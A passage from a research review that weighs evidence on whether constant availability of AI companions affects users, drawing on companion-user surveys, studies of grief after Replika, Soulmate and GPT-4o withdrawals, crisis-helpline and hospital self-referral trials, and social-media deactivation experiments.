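To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to record when a problem began, when the person first mentioned it to AI and when they first contacted a friend, a helpline or a professional. The Character.AI surveys did not collect these dates. Zhang and colleagues warn that a poor response from a chatbot could delay contact with someone who can help, and they list such delays as a subject for future research. Even accurate dates would leave some doubt, because people with milder problems may both prefer AI and need a doctor less.

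### Having nobody to ask and not wanting to ask

Shi and colleagues give two reasons why people confide in AI. Friends and therapists may be unavailable, especially late at night or straight after an argument with the person one would normally call. People also avoid confiding in others who are available, because they fear embarrassment, judgement or being a burden.

Restricting access to a companion would affect people differently. Someone with nobody to call would lose the conversation, while someone avoiding people might eventually speak to a friend or might say nothing. For people who avoid human help, including some of the teenagers on Reddit, a companion's privacy may matter more than the hours it is available.

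Surveys often confuse people who have no one to approach with people who have family or friends but don't confide in them. Zhang and colleagues measured social networks by asking how many relatives and friends people felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. A man who sees his five brothers every Sunday but is too ashamed to mention his debts might answer "none". A man who has no family and has recently moved to a new city might give the same answer, and both would count as having small networks. Chen and colleagues used a scale that also counts contact and practical help, which separates the two men better, but they report the total score, which can obscure the difference.

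Most companion users seem to have other people in their lives. In the survey of 666 Chinese users by Liu, Shih and colleagues, 12% had no face-to-face contact with family or friends in a typical week, while 72% had some on at least three days. A third used AI mainly for psychological support or to confide in it. The team recruited through online communities of companion users, so the survey may have missed the most isolated people. Regular contact also doesn't mean a person has someone to confide in, particularly if the family is the problem.

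Surveys need separate questions about access to professional care. Someone may turn to AI because there is a six-month wait for a therapist, because therapy is too expensive, or because they don't want therapy. Researchers could ask people whether they had looked for help in the past year, what happened if they had, and whom they would have told if AI had been unavailable. Answers to the last question would be partly guesswork, but the first two would distinguish people who had tried and failed to get care from people who had never tried.

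### Companions and social inequality

If AI companions mainly serve people who cannot get human help, they could make access to support more equal but access to human contact less equal. Arslanagic-Wakefield argues in *Artificial intelligence could turn human contact into a prerogative of the wealthy* that AI may make human contact a privilege. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *To Bot or Not to Bot* describes a similar tension in social services, where AI could widen access to resources while reducing access to human connection.

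Constant availability makes it tempting to replace human services with AI. A helpline or day centre needs more staff to stay open overnight, while a chatbot costs little more to run at night than by day. A service with a long waiting list could offer AI to everyone immediately and later find it hard to justify paying for people, though wealthier clients could still pay for a therapist.

Companions would deepen inequality in this way only if disadvantaged people relied on them more and got less from them than from the human contact they replaced. The survey evidence for greater reliance is mixed. In Guangzhou, 27% of companion users had low incomes, compared with 31% of other respondents, and users were better educated. Poorer older people there seem more likely to go without AI than to depend on it for lack of alternatives. On Character.AI, however, non-binary users were about 18 percentage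 points more likely than women to name companionship as their main use. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people in marginalised groups may turn to chatbots when they lack support offline.

It is also unclear whether disadvantaged people get less from AI companions. Chen and colleagues found the most favourable results among people with few human ties, while Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship with a chatbot made up for a small social network. Both results concern social ties rather than income, and a poor family may have relatives who visit every day.

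The effects may also reach people who never use an AI companion. In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues note that when someone spends time with a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend loses company too. They draw on the political scientist Robert Putnam's argument that taking part in social life maintains trust and mutual support. If many people in a neighbourhood withdrew a little, it could become lonelier for those who did not, particularly people who can't afford to travel or pay for activities elsewhere.

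Surveys of individual users are badly suited to detecting the loss of human contact when AI replaces staffed services. If a council closed an evening drop-in centre because residents could now talk to AI, people who had gone there for company would lose it whether or not they had a companion app. Researchers would have to compare areas that replaced staffed services with areas that kept them, and include residents who don't use AI.

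## Parasocial relationships and the loss of access

Companies sometimes withdraw an AI companion or change it so much that users no longer recognise it. Users' distress when this happens is good evidence that they were attached, but weaker evidence about constant availability, partly because in most of the best-known cases the chatbot still answered at once, day or night. For comparison, television viewers became attached to characters they could see only once a week.

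### Bonds with people on a screen

In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described para-social interaction between audiences and the hosts of American radio and television programmes. The hosts spoke as if chatting to a friend, and some listeners and viewers came to feel that they knew them. A parasocial relationship is a person's lasting bond of this kind with a media figure or fictional character who does not know them. Horton and Wohl thought part of the attraction was that the host appeared regularly, so audiences could count on the show and plan their evenings around it. Scheduled contact like this can make a figure dependable without constant availability.

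In *Social surrogacy*, Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg (2009) tested whether favourite programmes can give people a sense of belonging when they lack real company. In questionnaires, 701 students reported turning to favourite programmes when they felt lonely, according to the University at Buffalo. The researchers then ran experiments in which they threatened some students' sense of belonging by having them write about a fight with somebody close to them. Students next wrote about either a favourite programme or another one. Those whose sense of belonging was under threat spent longer writing about the favourite.

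The next experiment limited the second essay to six minutes and measured how students felt. Thinking about a favourite programme protected their self-esteem and mood after the threat, while thinking about another programme did not. The blogger Neurocritic (2009) notes that the effect on feelings of rejection was only a trend. In the last study, thinking about a favourite programme made words related to rejection come to mind less readily.

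Nobody watched anything in these experiments, and Neurocritic points out that the researchers still needed to test actual viewing. The design is still relevant to availability because people can think about a favourite character at any hour without a television, so some of the comfort of a parasocial bond may not depend on access. Derrick and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and the experiments measured feelings within a single session.

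### Beside human ties or in place of them

Horton and Wohl believed that parasocial bonds usually complemented an ordinary social life and became a problem only when they replaced it. The surrogacy experiments can't show which of these happened, because the researchers did not record whom the students contacted afterwards. Somebody who feels better after thinking about a favourite programme might be more willing to ring the friend they had fought with, or might no longer see the need.

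Many companion users say they have room for both human and AI relationships. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), nearly all the Replika users interviewed would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed, though many rejected the idea of having to choose. One said a human partner provided excitement and an AI partner provided stability. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a Reddit user with borderline personality disorder who says that talking to people is exhausting and that chatting with a companion leaves more energy for human friends.

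Other accounts sound more like displacement. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married father who spent more and more time in a role-play app as a prince protected by a female knight. He loved his family and decided to uninstall the app, but felt empty afterward. He had his wife and children throughout, so a lack of company does not explain the attachment.

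Unlike a television character, an AI companion answers the individual user, may remember earlier conversations and is always available. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, expected these differences to make the bond unusually close. They asked 101 Replika users from Reddit to rate several relationships. On average, users felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, and more satisfied and better supported, though they rated a close family member higher still. These were committed users who also felt about as close to colleagues as to apps and brands, so the ranking probably wouldn't hold for everyone who tries a companion.

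Comparing fictional characters with AI companions doesn't show which difference between them matters. Streaming has made many characters available at any hour too, but they can't reply, and viewers eventually run out of episodes.

### When a series stops

Media researchers call the end of a one-sided bond a parasocial break-up. In 2004, Jonathan Cohen asked Israeli viewers how they would feel if their favourite character went off the air. Those with an anxious attachment style expected to be the most upset.

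A strike by American screenwriters from November 2007 to February 2008 let researchers study how viewers reacted to a real interruption to television shows. Julie Lather and Emily Moyer-Gusé surveyed college students about it in *How Do We React When Our Favorite Characters Are Taken Away?* (2011). Students tended to be more distressed if they had a strong bond with a favourite character or watched television for company.

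The strike stopped new episodes, but viewers could still watch old ones, and most expected their series to return. The students were therefore missing only new weekly episodes. They could become attached to a character, and miss that character, without ever having had constant access to new material. As with AI companions, loneliness could explain the link between watching for company and distress, since lonelier students may have both watched more and taken the loss harder.

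### Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o

The best-known losses of AI companions differ in what the company took away.

| Event | What users lost | What they could still reach at any hour | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic role-play | The same companion, with changed behaviour | None |
| Soulmate, September 2023 | The whole app | Nothing from Soulmate | About a week |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | One model in ChatGPT, for a few days | ChatGPT with GPT-5 | None to speak of |
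| GPT-4o, February 2026 | The same model, for good | ChatGPT with newer models | About two weeks |

Only the Soulmate closure ended access to the companion service altogether. In the other three cases, people grieved while a chatbot from the same company was still available all night. If they had only wanted round-the-clock conversation, the change should have bothered them much less.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play worldwide, and companions that had flirted the day before now changed the subject. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

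De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February that year. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 afterwards, while positive posts rose from about 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by about one point over the same weeks of 2022. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts.

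These figures are shares of posts, and the number of posts quadrupled while upset users had more reason to write, so the rise doesn't mean that five times as many users became unwell. The software also overcounted sadness. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had classed as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion.

In a follow-up experiment, the team asked 320 companion users to imagine an update to their own app. Mourning averaged 8 on a 100-point scale if the companion stayed the same and 51 if it turned cold. The score for a cold companion was 39 when users could go back to the old version. In another experiment, users imagined an improved companion that was also in love with more than 600 other people, and mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 for no change. These experiments are almost the reverse of the missing trial on availability,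 because they varied the companion and left access alone. Changing the companion was enough to produce a sense of loss, though imagined grief may differ from real grief.

In *Deletion, departure, death*, Jaime Banks (2024) asked 58 Soulmate users open-ended questions in the days before and after the service closed. Most experienced the closure as a literal or metaphorical death. A few were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught, according to Syracuse University's School of Information Studies. The study documents what the loss meant to these users, but without a distress scale or comparison group, it can't show how common severe distress was.

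OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It removed the model on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days, after protests. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model permanently, and did so on 13 February. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English #Keep4o posts from the first protest, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks.

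Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts across both withdrawals. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of the relationship, and 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers. Wu had no category for availability, and campaigners had little reason to mention it because GPT-5 was equally available. Many campaigners complained that the newer models were cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, disputes that explanation.

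### Comparing many disruptions

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) covers 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, because a few famous protests could give a misleading picture. For 19 of the disruptions, the researchers collected more than 7 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used discussions of films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider shifts in mood.

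On average, anxiety, stress and suicidal expression rose immediately after the change, and grief language became more intense. Reactions on several measures were worse when the change removed something users needed to continue the relationship, or when the company gave them no help with the transition, such as a way to export their chats.

The team measured distress with software that detects word patterns and was trained on forums about problems such as depression and suicide. The software is reportedly about 90% accurate, but people discussing how a company "killed" their companions may use similar words without being suicidal. The increases are still worrying because even a small real rise in suicidal thoughts would be serious.

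Seven of the 30 events resemble a change in availability more closely than any of the famous cases do. In these, the companion remained, but the company reduced how much, how long or how often people could use it, or how much of the conversation was kept. They include message limits and Character.AI's restrictions on minors. Comparing these events with complete withdrawals would help separate losing access from losing the companion. However, Do and colleagues built their statistical model around four risk factors rather than the type of change, so it gives no separate estimate for limits on use. Some of the seven also involved more than access. When Chai hid chats older than 14 days, for example, users lost part of their shared history.

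### Why grief is not proof of harm

People grieve when good relationships end. A widow's distress after forty years of marriage doesn't suggest that her husband was bad for her, or that they should have spent fewer evenings together. Similarly, a companion may have improved someone's life until the day they lost it, even if they react severely to the loss.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied a Reddit community whose members often reported both benefit and loss. Among 1,506 highly ranked posts, about 17% were mainly about coping with updates and loss. The researchers' software classed 25% of posts as describing a clear net benefit from AI companionship and 3% as describing net harm, while 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependence. A supportive forum will attract satisfied users, so these figures don't establish that benefits are more common than harms. But they show that grief over updates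 can be widespread in a group where few people say they are worse off.

One user described losing GPT-4o for a week as "crushing" and the day it returned as one of the best of their life. This reaction could be a sign of emotional dependence, or it could be the relief anyone would feel when a friend comes back from intensive care.

Studies of withdrawals mostly compare people before and after a loss, rather than people with more and less access. The multiplier reading predicts that unlimited access strengthens the bond and so makes the loss worse, but researchers can't test this in a group of users who all had the same access.

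De Freitas and colleagues found a hint that availability doesn't create attachment on its own. They asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various things if each ceased to exist. Replika scored 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet, 55 for a favourite game character and 47 for a favourite brand. Users also expected to mourn Replika more than their favourite voice assistant, which is also available at any hour. This fits the multiplier reading better. But voice assistants differ from Replika in many other ways, and the researchers recruited people through Replika's official channels with the help of its chief executive.

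### What people did next

Most of the Soulmate users in Banks's study tried to recreate their companions on other platforms, but participants in the #Keep4o protest seldom discussed moving. Lai found few accounts of people doing so, and only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Lai suggests that users saw the companion as inseparable from the model. People who had happily settled in with another chatbot would also have had little reason to keep campaigning, so the hashtag overrepresents those who hadn't moved on.

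More recent withdrawals in China produced a wider range of responses. On 15 July 2026, when new national rules on humanlike AI services took effect, Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion feature. ByteDance's Doubao gave users until 15 October to transfer their characters to a sister app. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 89 posts on the social network RedNote, with more than 3,000 comments and replies. Some users kept their original companions, some moved or rebuilt them, and others put their effort elsewhere or gave up. Saving the chat history didn't always bring back the familiar personality.

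Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a student named Li, who had at one time talked to her companion for more than five hours a day. She tried to replace it with similar characters on other platforms, but found that each fell short. Another user, Chen, had modelled a companion on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She found it more attentive than he had been and always available, and it made her cling to the past. She was grief-stricken when it closed, and would gladly have paid to get it back. Her account is unusual because it connects availability with harm, but a companion built to imitate an ex might keep anyone from moving on, even if it were available for only an hour a day.

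Some users found human company through the loss. Soulmate users supported one another in forums, and a Doubao user who joined a protest on RedNote felt that everyone was united. It is unknown whether this contact lasted or extended to anything other than the companion.

Choosing to leave may make the loss easier. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found more signs of closure in Reddit posts about endings that users had chosen, while people who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to fix the companion. However, people who choose to leave may have been less attached or already had other support. Advance warning also seems to help. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, described by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they knew beforehand that an immersive AI conversation would end, especially if they were strongly attached.

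None of these studies shows whether users later saw more of their friends, because they were too short or did not collect the right data. Do and colleagues ended their study after 14 days, and the Replika data end in February 2023, before the company restored the old version. The trial that blocked AI assistants tracked contact with people, but its participants mostly wanted practical help from the assistants.

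The retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 was a good opportunity to study the loss of access. Two weeks' notice was ample time for a first survey, given how quickly Banks had started studying Soulmate. Researchers could have asked users about sleep, friends and loneliness before the retirement, then repeated the questions three months later and asked whether they had found another companion. Users who had found one would probably still have had constant access, so the most informative comparison would have been between them and people who stopped using companions altogether, even though users would have chosen their own group.

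## Crisis lines and other human help available day and night

Human services offered help at any hour long before AI companions did. In trials that randomly assigned some patients to have such access, the extra access made little measurable difference on average, and most people used it sparingly. In the records of one national helpline, however, a small group of isolated and often ill people make more than half of the calls.

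### The green card trials

Evans, Morgan and colleagues (1999), in *Crisis telephone consultation for deliberate self-harm patients*, reported a trial of 827 people in hospital after harming themselves. Everyone received the usual treatment, and 417 people, chosen at random, also received a green card that let them phone an on-call psychiatrist at any hour for the next six months.

The card did not reduce self-harm. After 12 months, 90 of the 417 people in the card group (21.6%) had returned to hospital after harming themselves again, compared with 77 of the 410 people without a card (18.8%). The odds ratio was 1.19 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.67), where anything above 1 means more repetition in the card group. That range runs from about 10 fewer people repeating in the card group to nearly 40 more.

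The results differed somewhat between people who had harmed themselves for the first time and people who had done so before.

| History of self-harm | Repeated, with card | Repeated, without card | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First episode | 30 (13.6%) | 31 (15%) | 0.89 (0.52–1.52) |
| Earlier episodes | 60 (30.9%) | 45 (22.5%) | 1.54 (0.98–2.42) |

The gap between the two odds ratios could easily be due to chance. At six months the card had seemed more helpful to people with a first episode (odds ratio 0.64), but Evans and colleagues called their subgroup conclusions speculative, and most of the apparent benefit had disappeared by 12 months.

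They had some reason to hope for a benefit, because a 1993 study had given a more favourable result. In *Secondary Prevention of Non-Fatal Deliberate Self-Harm*, Morgan and Jones offered people who had harmed themselves for the first time quick access to trainee psychiatrists. A year later, they had made fewer demands on services than a control group, and fewer of them had harmed themselves or seriously threatened to. This result is hard to compare with the later trial's because it counts threats together with actual self-harm. Being able to phone a doctor might reduce threats without changing how often people hurt themselves.

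Only 70 of the 417 people given a card in the larger trial phoned, most of them once, and nobody phoned more than 16 times. Attachment theory suggests that a card could help even someone who never used it, but the researchers did not know how many people had kept the card or expected it to be useful.

The people who phoned were much more likely to harm themselves again than the other cardholders. The published odds ratio of 4.91 works out at about 34 of the 70 callers (49%), against 56 of the 347 people who never called (16%). Phoning a psychiatrist may not have caused this threefold difference, since callers were presumably in more trouble to begin with, although a clumsy response from a junior doctor could have left some of them feeling rejected. The randomised comparison shows a far smaller difference, which may be due to chance. Most research on heavy users of AI companions has only comparisons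 like the one between callers and non-callers.

### Frequent callers

People in Australia can phone Lifeline, the country's largest helpline, at any hour and as often as they like. Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues (2016), in *Frequent callers to telephone helplines*, analysed 411,725 calls that 98,174 people made between December 2011 and May 2013. They defined a frequent caller as someone who averaged two calls every three days over any period longer than a week. Only 3% of callers met this threshold, but they made 60% of the calls. They averaged about 95 calls each over the 18 months, while everybody else averaged fewer than two.

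The definition includes both someone who phoned six times in eight days after a bereavement and never again, and someone who phoned every night for a year. A stricter definition, such as at least 30 calls in a month, includes fewer people. *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines* (Mishara, 2024) reports that 185 people phoned the US national suicide prevention line that often in October 2020. They were 0.2% of callers but made 7% of the calls, averaging about 61 each that month.

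Pirkis and colleagues also surveyed 317 callers at two Lifeline centres, 69 of whom said they had phoned at least 20 times in the past month. Asked what had prompted their latest call, 86% of the 69 said they regularly phoned to let Lifeline know how they were feeling, 59% said they had nobody else to talk to, and 39% said they were in an immediate crisis. Most callers could choose more than one answer, and some gave both a regular call and a crisis as reasons.

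Of the 19 frequent callers who gave longer interviews, 15 were unable to work and 13 lived alone. The researchers distinguished people who phoned out of habit and could not resist the urge, people who wanted support with constant stress, and people who phoned when something upset them. They identified four influences common to all these callers: social isolation, anonymity, the rewarding experience of calling, and unrestricted access.

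This is fairly direct evidence that availability encourages heavy use of a human service, but it comes from 19 people explaining their own behaviour. Every caller had the same unrestricted access, and 97% did not become frequent callers. Isolation and illness better explain who phoned constantly than access does, which fits the enabling reading. The multiplier reading also fits if unlimited access turns an isolated person's need for company into a habit.

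Frequent helpline use did not seem to replace professional help in a study of 713 patients with symptoms of depression, described by Pirkis and colleagues. The 16 patients who used helplines at least once a week were more likely than the others to see psychologists and psychiatrists and to visit emergency departments. They were also less satisfied with their access to health services. Some callers may want a kind of conversation that clinics rarely offer. *Users’ Perspectives on Crisis Helplines in Relation to Professional Mental Health Services* cites research suggesting that callers like talking to volunteers as a person rather than as a patient.

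Crisis calls may do a great deal of good. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025), nearly 98% of suicidal callers to the US line thought their call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. As with the students who credited Replika with preventing a suicide attempt, nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. It is also unclear whether repeated calls help as much as the first. Mishara, Côté and Dargis note in *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers* that others have questioned whether frequent calling has any therapeutic benefit.

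### Whether to limit calls

Helplines have reason to consider limiting calls, both to be fair to other callers and because unlimited calls may keep people dependent on the service. Lifeline answered 735,000 of the 884,000 crisis calls it received in 2014, and it could have answered more if frequent callers had phoned less. Pirkis and colleagues argue that anonymity and unlimited access reinforce frequent calling without meeting the needs behind it.

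They propose replacing much of this on-demand contact with scheduled contact. A frequent caller who agreed would have a specially trained worker, clear goals and set times to phone, some outside business hours. Calls might start daily and taper to weekly, fortnightly and eventually monthly. The caller could still use the ordinary line in an acute crisis.

There is only weak evidence that limiting calls helps callers. Pirkis and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found only three studies of interventions. Limiting calls or assigning a particular worker showed promise for reducing the number or length of calls and, less clearly, for reducing suicidality. But a cap on calls will almost inevitably reduce calls, whether or not it helps the callers. The researchers wanted a randomised trial of the new service they proposed, partly because people might use it on top of the old one and become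 more reliant on both.

In *How to Manage and Support People Who Call/Contact Crisis Support Services Frequently* (2026), LifeLine International, a global association of crisis lines, advises against "punitive denial of service" and discretionary limits. It considers these measures ineffective and possibly harmful. It also points out that frequent callers are more likely than others to be suicidal, which means a refused call may come from someone in danger.

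The same guidance acknowledges that unmanaged frequent calling can be harmful, and suggests that helplines consider the model with set calling times. It also recommends talking openly with people about how often they phone and keeping each call to a single problem. LifeLine International and the Australian researchers both favour limits that the caller helps to set, and both want people in a crisis to still have someone to phone.

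### Lifeline's outbound calls

Lifeline Australia has since tried phoning frequent callers itself. Its *Frequent Help Seeker Project Alpha Closure Report & Recommendations* (2025) describes a project from April to November 2024 that covered 874 people who had each phoned at least 48 times in 90 days. Nearly three-quarters of them lived alone. Nine experienced workers took calls only from this group. They also picked out callers who seemed suitable for a programme in which a worker phoned them when they were not in crisis and helped them plan for the next crisis.

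Calls to Lifeline from people in the programme fell from 65 to 30 per 30 days, and their time spent talking fell from 22 hours to 11. They could still phone at any hour. If the programme caused the drop, it is evidence for adding scheduled contact, but it doesn't show that restricting on-demand contact would work.

The report mentions no control group and does not give the number of participants. Without a comparison, it is impossible to tell how far their calls would have fallen anyway. Someone who phones 65 times in a month may be having an unusually bad month, and such months tend to be followed by better ones, an effect called regression to the mean. This could matter here because participants in the outbound programme started at more than twice the average rate for the whole group. The nine workers answered 5,413 calls, which was 3% of all the calls the 874 people made, so the group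 averaged roughly 26 calls a month each.

Some of the callers may have phoned that often for years, in which case regression to the mean would explain little. The workers may also have chosen people who seemed ready to change. Lifeline could have settled both questions by listing suitable callers, phoning a random half of them, and comparing the two halves before phoning the rest.

The project changed how Lifeline regards these callers. Colin Seery, its chief executive, writes that the organisation used to discuss whether they were a problem to solve. It now considers answering their calls to be suicide prevention, even though they make up less than 1% of its users and take 45.5% of its talk time.

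### Admission to hospital on request

A trial in southern Sweden shows how much people's use of services can fall without any new help. Westling, Daukantaitė and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Brief Admission to Hospital by Self-referral for Individuals Who Self-harm*, recruited 125 adults who harmed themselves or were repeatedly suicidal. In the previous six months, all had spent at least a week in hospital or gone to an emergency department at least three times. The researchers randomly gave half the right to admit themselves to a psychiatric ward for up to three nights, three times a month, without having to persuade a doctor that they were ill enough. Both groups kept their usual treatment.

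| Average days in hospital | Six months before the trial | First six months | Next six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| With self-referral | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Without self-referral | 52 | 41 | 29 |

In Westling and colleagues' study, hospital days fell by half among people who could admit themselves and by 43% among people who could not, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Without the second group, self-referral might have appeared to halve the time patients spent in hospital. Some earlier studies without control groups had reported similarly large reductions, but a Norwegian trial and a Danish study with matched controls did not confirm them either.

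Self-referral combines assured access with a firm cap, but it may not be a good model for limiting AI companions because most people came nowhere near the cap. They could have used up to 54 nights in six months. In *Brief Admission by Self‐Referral*, Daukantaitė, Lindkvist and colleagues (2025) followed 62 of the participants for four years after they gained access. These participants averaged about 8 days of self-referred admission in the first six months and fewer than 4 in the last.

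The average again hides a small group of heavy users. Forty people used self-referral very little throughout, 14 used it often at first and then less, and eight used it heavily for all four years. Those eight tended to have more difficulty looking after themselves, though this could be chance in such a small sample. Six of them said self-referral had helped them a lot. The follow-up covers only half of the original participants and excludes six people who died by suicide or from complications of self-harm, so the fall in use may not apply to the people who were most ill.

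Nobody in the trial had unlimited self-referral, so the trial can't show whether the cap did any good. A few participants would have liked to stay a day or two longer. Others most wanted to admit themselves in the evening or at night, but their units did not allow this, even though the service was designed for easy access.

Many participants valued the right to self-referral more than the admissions themselves. One person who rarely used it wrote that "knowing that I have the possibility" had made distressing times easier to tolerate. For such people, that right seems to have served as a secure base. This could explain some of the decline in use, although people whose lives had improved would have used the ward less anyway.

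The guarantee had an unexpected drawback for some people. One participant reported that emergency staff refused to help until all three of that month's self-referred admissions had been used up. Another gave up the right to self-referral because it led to too many such arguments. Clinics could make the same mistake with AI companions if they assumed that a patient who can talk to a chatbot all night already has support.

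### Phoning a therapist between sessions

Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a treatment for people who repeatedly harm themselves or feel suicidal, includes phone calls to the therapist outside office hours. According to *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder*, some patients find it hard to ask for help and come to rely on self-harm to get it. Therapists therefore encourage them to phone before they hurt themselves. During the call, the therapist reminds the patient of skills such as tolerating distress and coaches them in using one.

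According to learning theory, a therapist's attention may reward self-harm if the therapist is easy to reach only after an episode. *Reviewing the availability, efficacy and clinical utility of Telepsychology* (van Leeuwen, Sinnaeve and colleagues, 2021) describes a finding that fits this idea, from the first trial of dialectical behavior therapy (DBT). Patients in DBT and in ordinary treatment phoned their therapists about equally often. Patients who phoned more also harmed themselves more in ordinary treatment, but not in DBT. The terms on which patients could phone may have mattered more than the number of calls, though these are correlations within each group.

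Phone coaching usually involves only a few short calls. In one study that van Leeuwen and colleagues review, therapists received an average of 2.55 calls a month. In another, of patients with eating disorders, calls lasted about six minutes on average. Therapists also set personal limits on when and how often patients may phone, and teach patients to ask for help in ways that make a therapist glad to answer. Even so, many therapists refuse to offer phone coaching, which is a common obstacle to setting up DBT in ordinary clinics.

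More frequent contact between sessions was associated with greater satisfaction, fewer psychosocial problems and a lower risk of dropout, but patients who already got on well with their therapist may have been more willing to phone. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found no randomised trial of what phone coaching adds to dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT).

A Dutch trial did test out-of-hours calls in a different treatment, schema therapy for borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable emotions and relationships and often by self-harm. Advocates of schema therapy thought patients needed to be able to reach their therapist between sessions, partly to disprove their belief that nobody really cared about them. But the prospect of taking these calls had deterred some therapists from joining a pilot study. In *Implementation of outpatient schema therapy for borderline personality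 disorder*, Nadort, Arntz and colleagues (2009) therefore randomly assigned half the therapists at each centre to take crisis calls outside office hours. The other half gave the same therapy without the calls.

After 18 months, 42% of the 62 patients had recovered, and out-of-hours access had made no significant difference on any measure. Nadort and colleagues had planned to use a quality-of-life questionnaire that covered social relationships and independence as well as health. *Wild at heart and weird on top* (Nadort, 2012) gives the results after three years, when 48% of patients with out-of-hours access and 50% of those without it had recovered. The two groups also had similar dropout rates and gave similar ratings of the relationship with their therapist. Of the 31 patients who could phone out of hours, nine never did, and the median was 10 calls in three years.

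Nadort and colleagues kept the kind of help the same and varied the hours at which patients could get it, a comparison that is missing for AI companions. Clinicians would expect these patients to be especially sensitive to a therapist's absence. The results do not support the direct reading, and they suggest that most patients did not need a therapist at night to recover.

The trial was too small to settle either point. It could reliably detect only a medium or large effect, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio of recovery ran from 0.42 to 4.25. It also had no specific measure of emotional dependence on the therapist, the outcome that matters most in the argument about companions. Patients can also appreciate access that does not speed their recovery. In *Schema therapy for borderline personality disorder*, an interview study, 13 patients said they valued being able to email their therapist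 outside working hours because it made them feel more secure.

### How a companion differs

People hold back from using human help even when no rule stops them. One Swedish participant who felt stable stopped using self-referral because "that spot should go to someone else", and others felt guilty about taking up space on the ward. Users of an AI companion have no such reason to hold back. A median of 10 calls in three years is therefore a poor guide to how much the same people would use a companion, with which they could exchange 10 messages in a few minutes.

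Because a helpline has limited capacity, it can justify restricting frequent callers by pointing to the other people who then get through. Closing an AI companion at night frees very little for anyone else, so the company has to show that the closure benefits the users themselves. That benefit is the least supported part of the case for limits, even for helplines.

Human services also have a narrower purpose than a companion. A crisis worker checks whether the caller is safe, concentrates on one problem and ends the call. A DBT therapist wants the patient to put down the phone and try a skill. If out-of-hours access to this kind of help does no harm, that doesn't show that out-of-hours access to an affectionate character who asks for one more message is equally safe, and on the multiplier reading it would be less safe. Designers could give a companion a therapist's habits without changing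 its hours, or they could schedule its sessions.

A human listener has both advantages and disadvantages compared with an AI companion. Crisis workers can find frequent callers draining, and callers may notice. Callers often have to repeat their story to a new worker, which some people in Lifeline's project found distressing. A companion with memory would spare them that. But a worker can hear a change in a caller's voice and involve colleagues, while a companion can usually only refer the user to a human service such as the helpline.

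Many frequent callers phone helplines just to say how they are feeling. If AI companions took half of those calls, helplines could answer more people in acute danger. But for somebody who lives alone, the nightly call may be the only conversation with another person that day, and a companion would then replace some of the little human contact that person has. Many frequent callers might also be unable to switch to a companion. When Lifeline's workers tried directing frequent callers to self-help material on its website, they found that many had trouble getting online.

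## Experiments that restrict social media

In most of the dozens of trials so far, people who gave up social media or cut down for a few weeks felt slightly better on average, and they spent much of the time they saved on other apps. These experiments matter here because social media, like an AI companion, is available at any hour and never has to end. Most of the trials cut off access to a whole platform, which removed its content along with its availability. A few capped daily use, and a British pilot cut off access to the apps only at night.

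### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with 2,897 Facebook users before the 2018 American midterm elections. The researchers randomly assigned some users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Well-being in this group rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. The group also knew less about the news and was less politically polarised.

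After a month without Facebook, participants used it much less than they had before and put a lower money value on it. Most of them were evidently not desperate to return to a service that is always available.

Two of the same researchers later worked with Meta on two much larger trials, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. About a quarter of each sample received $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so both groups had similar reasons to expect some benefit.

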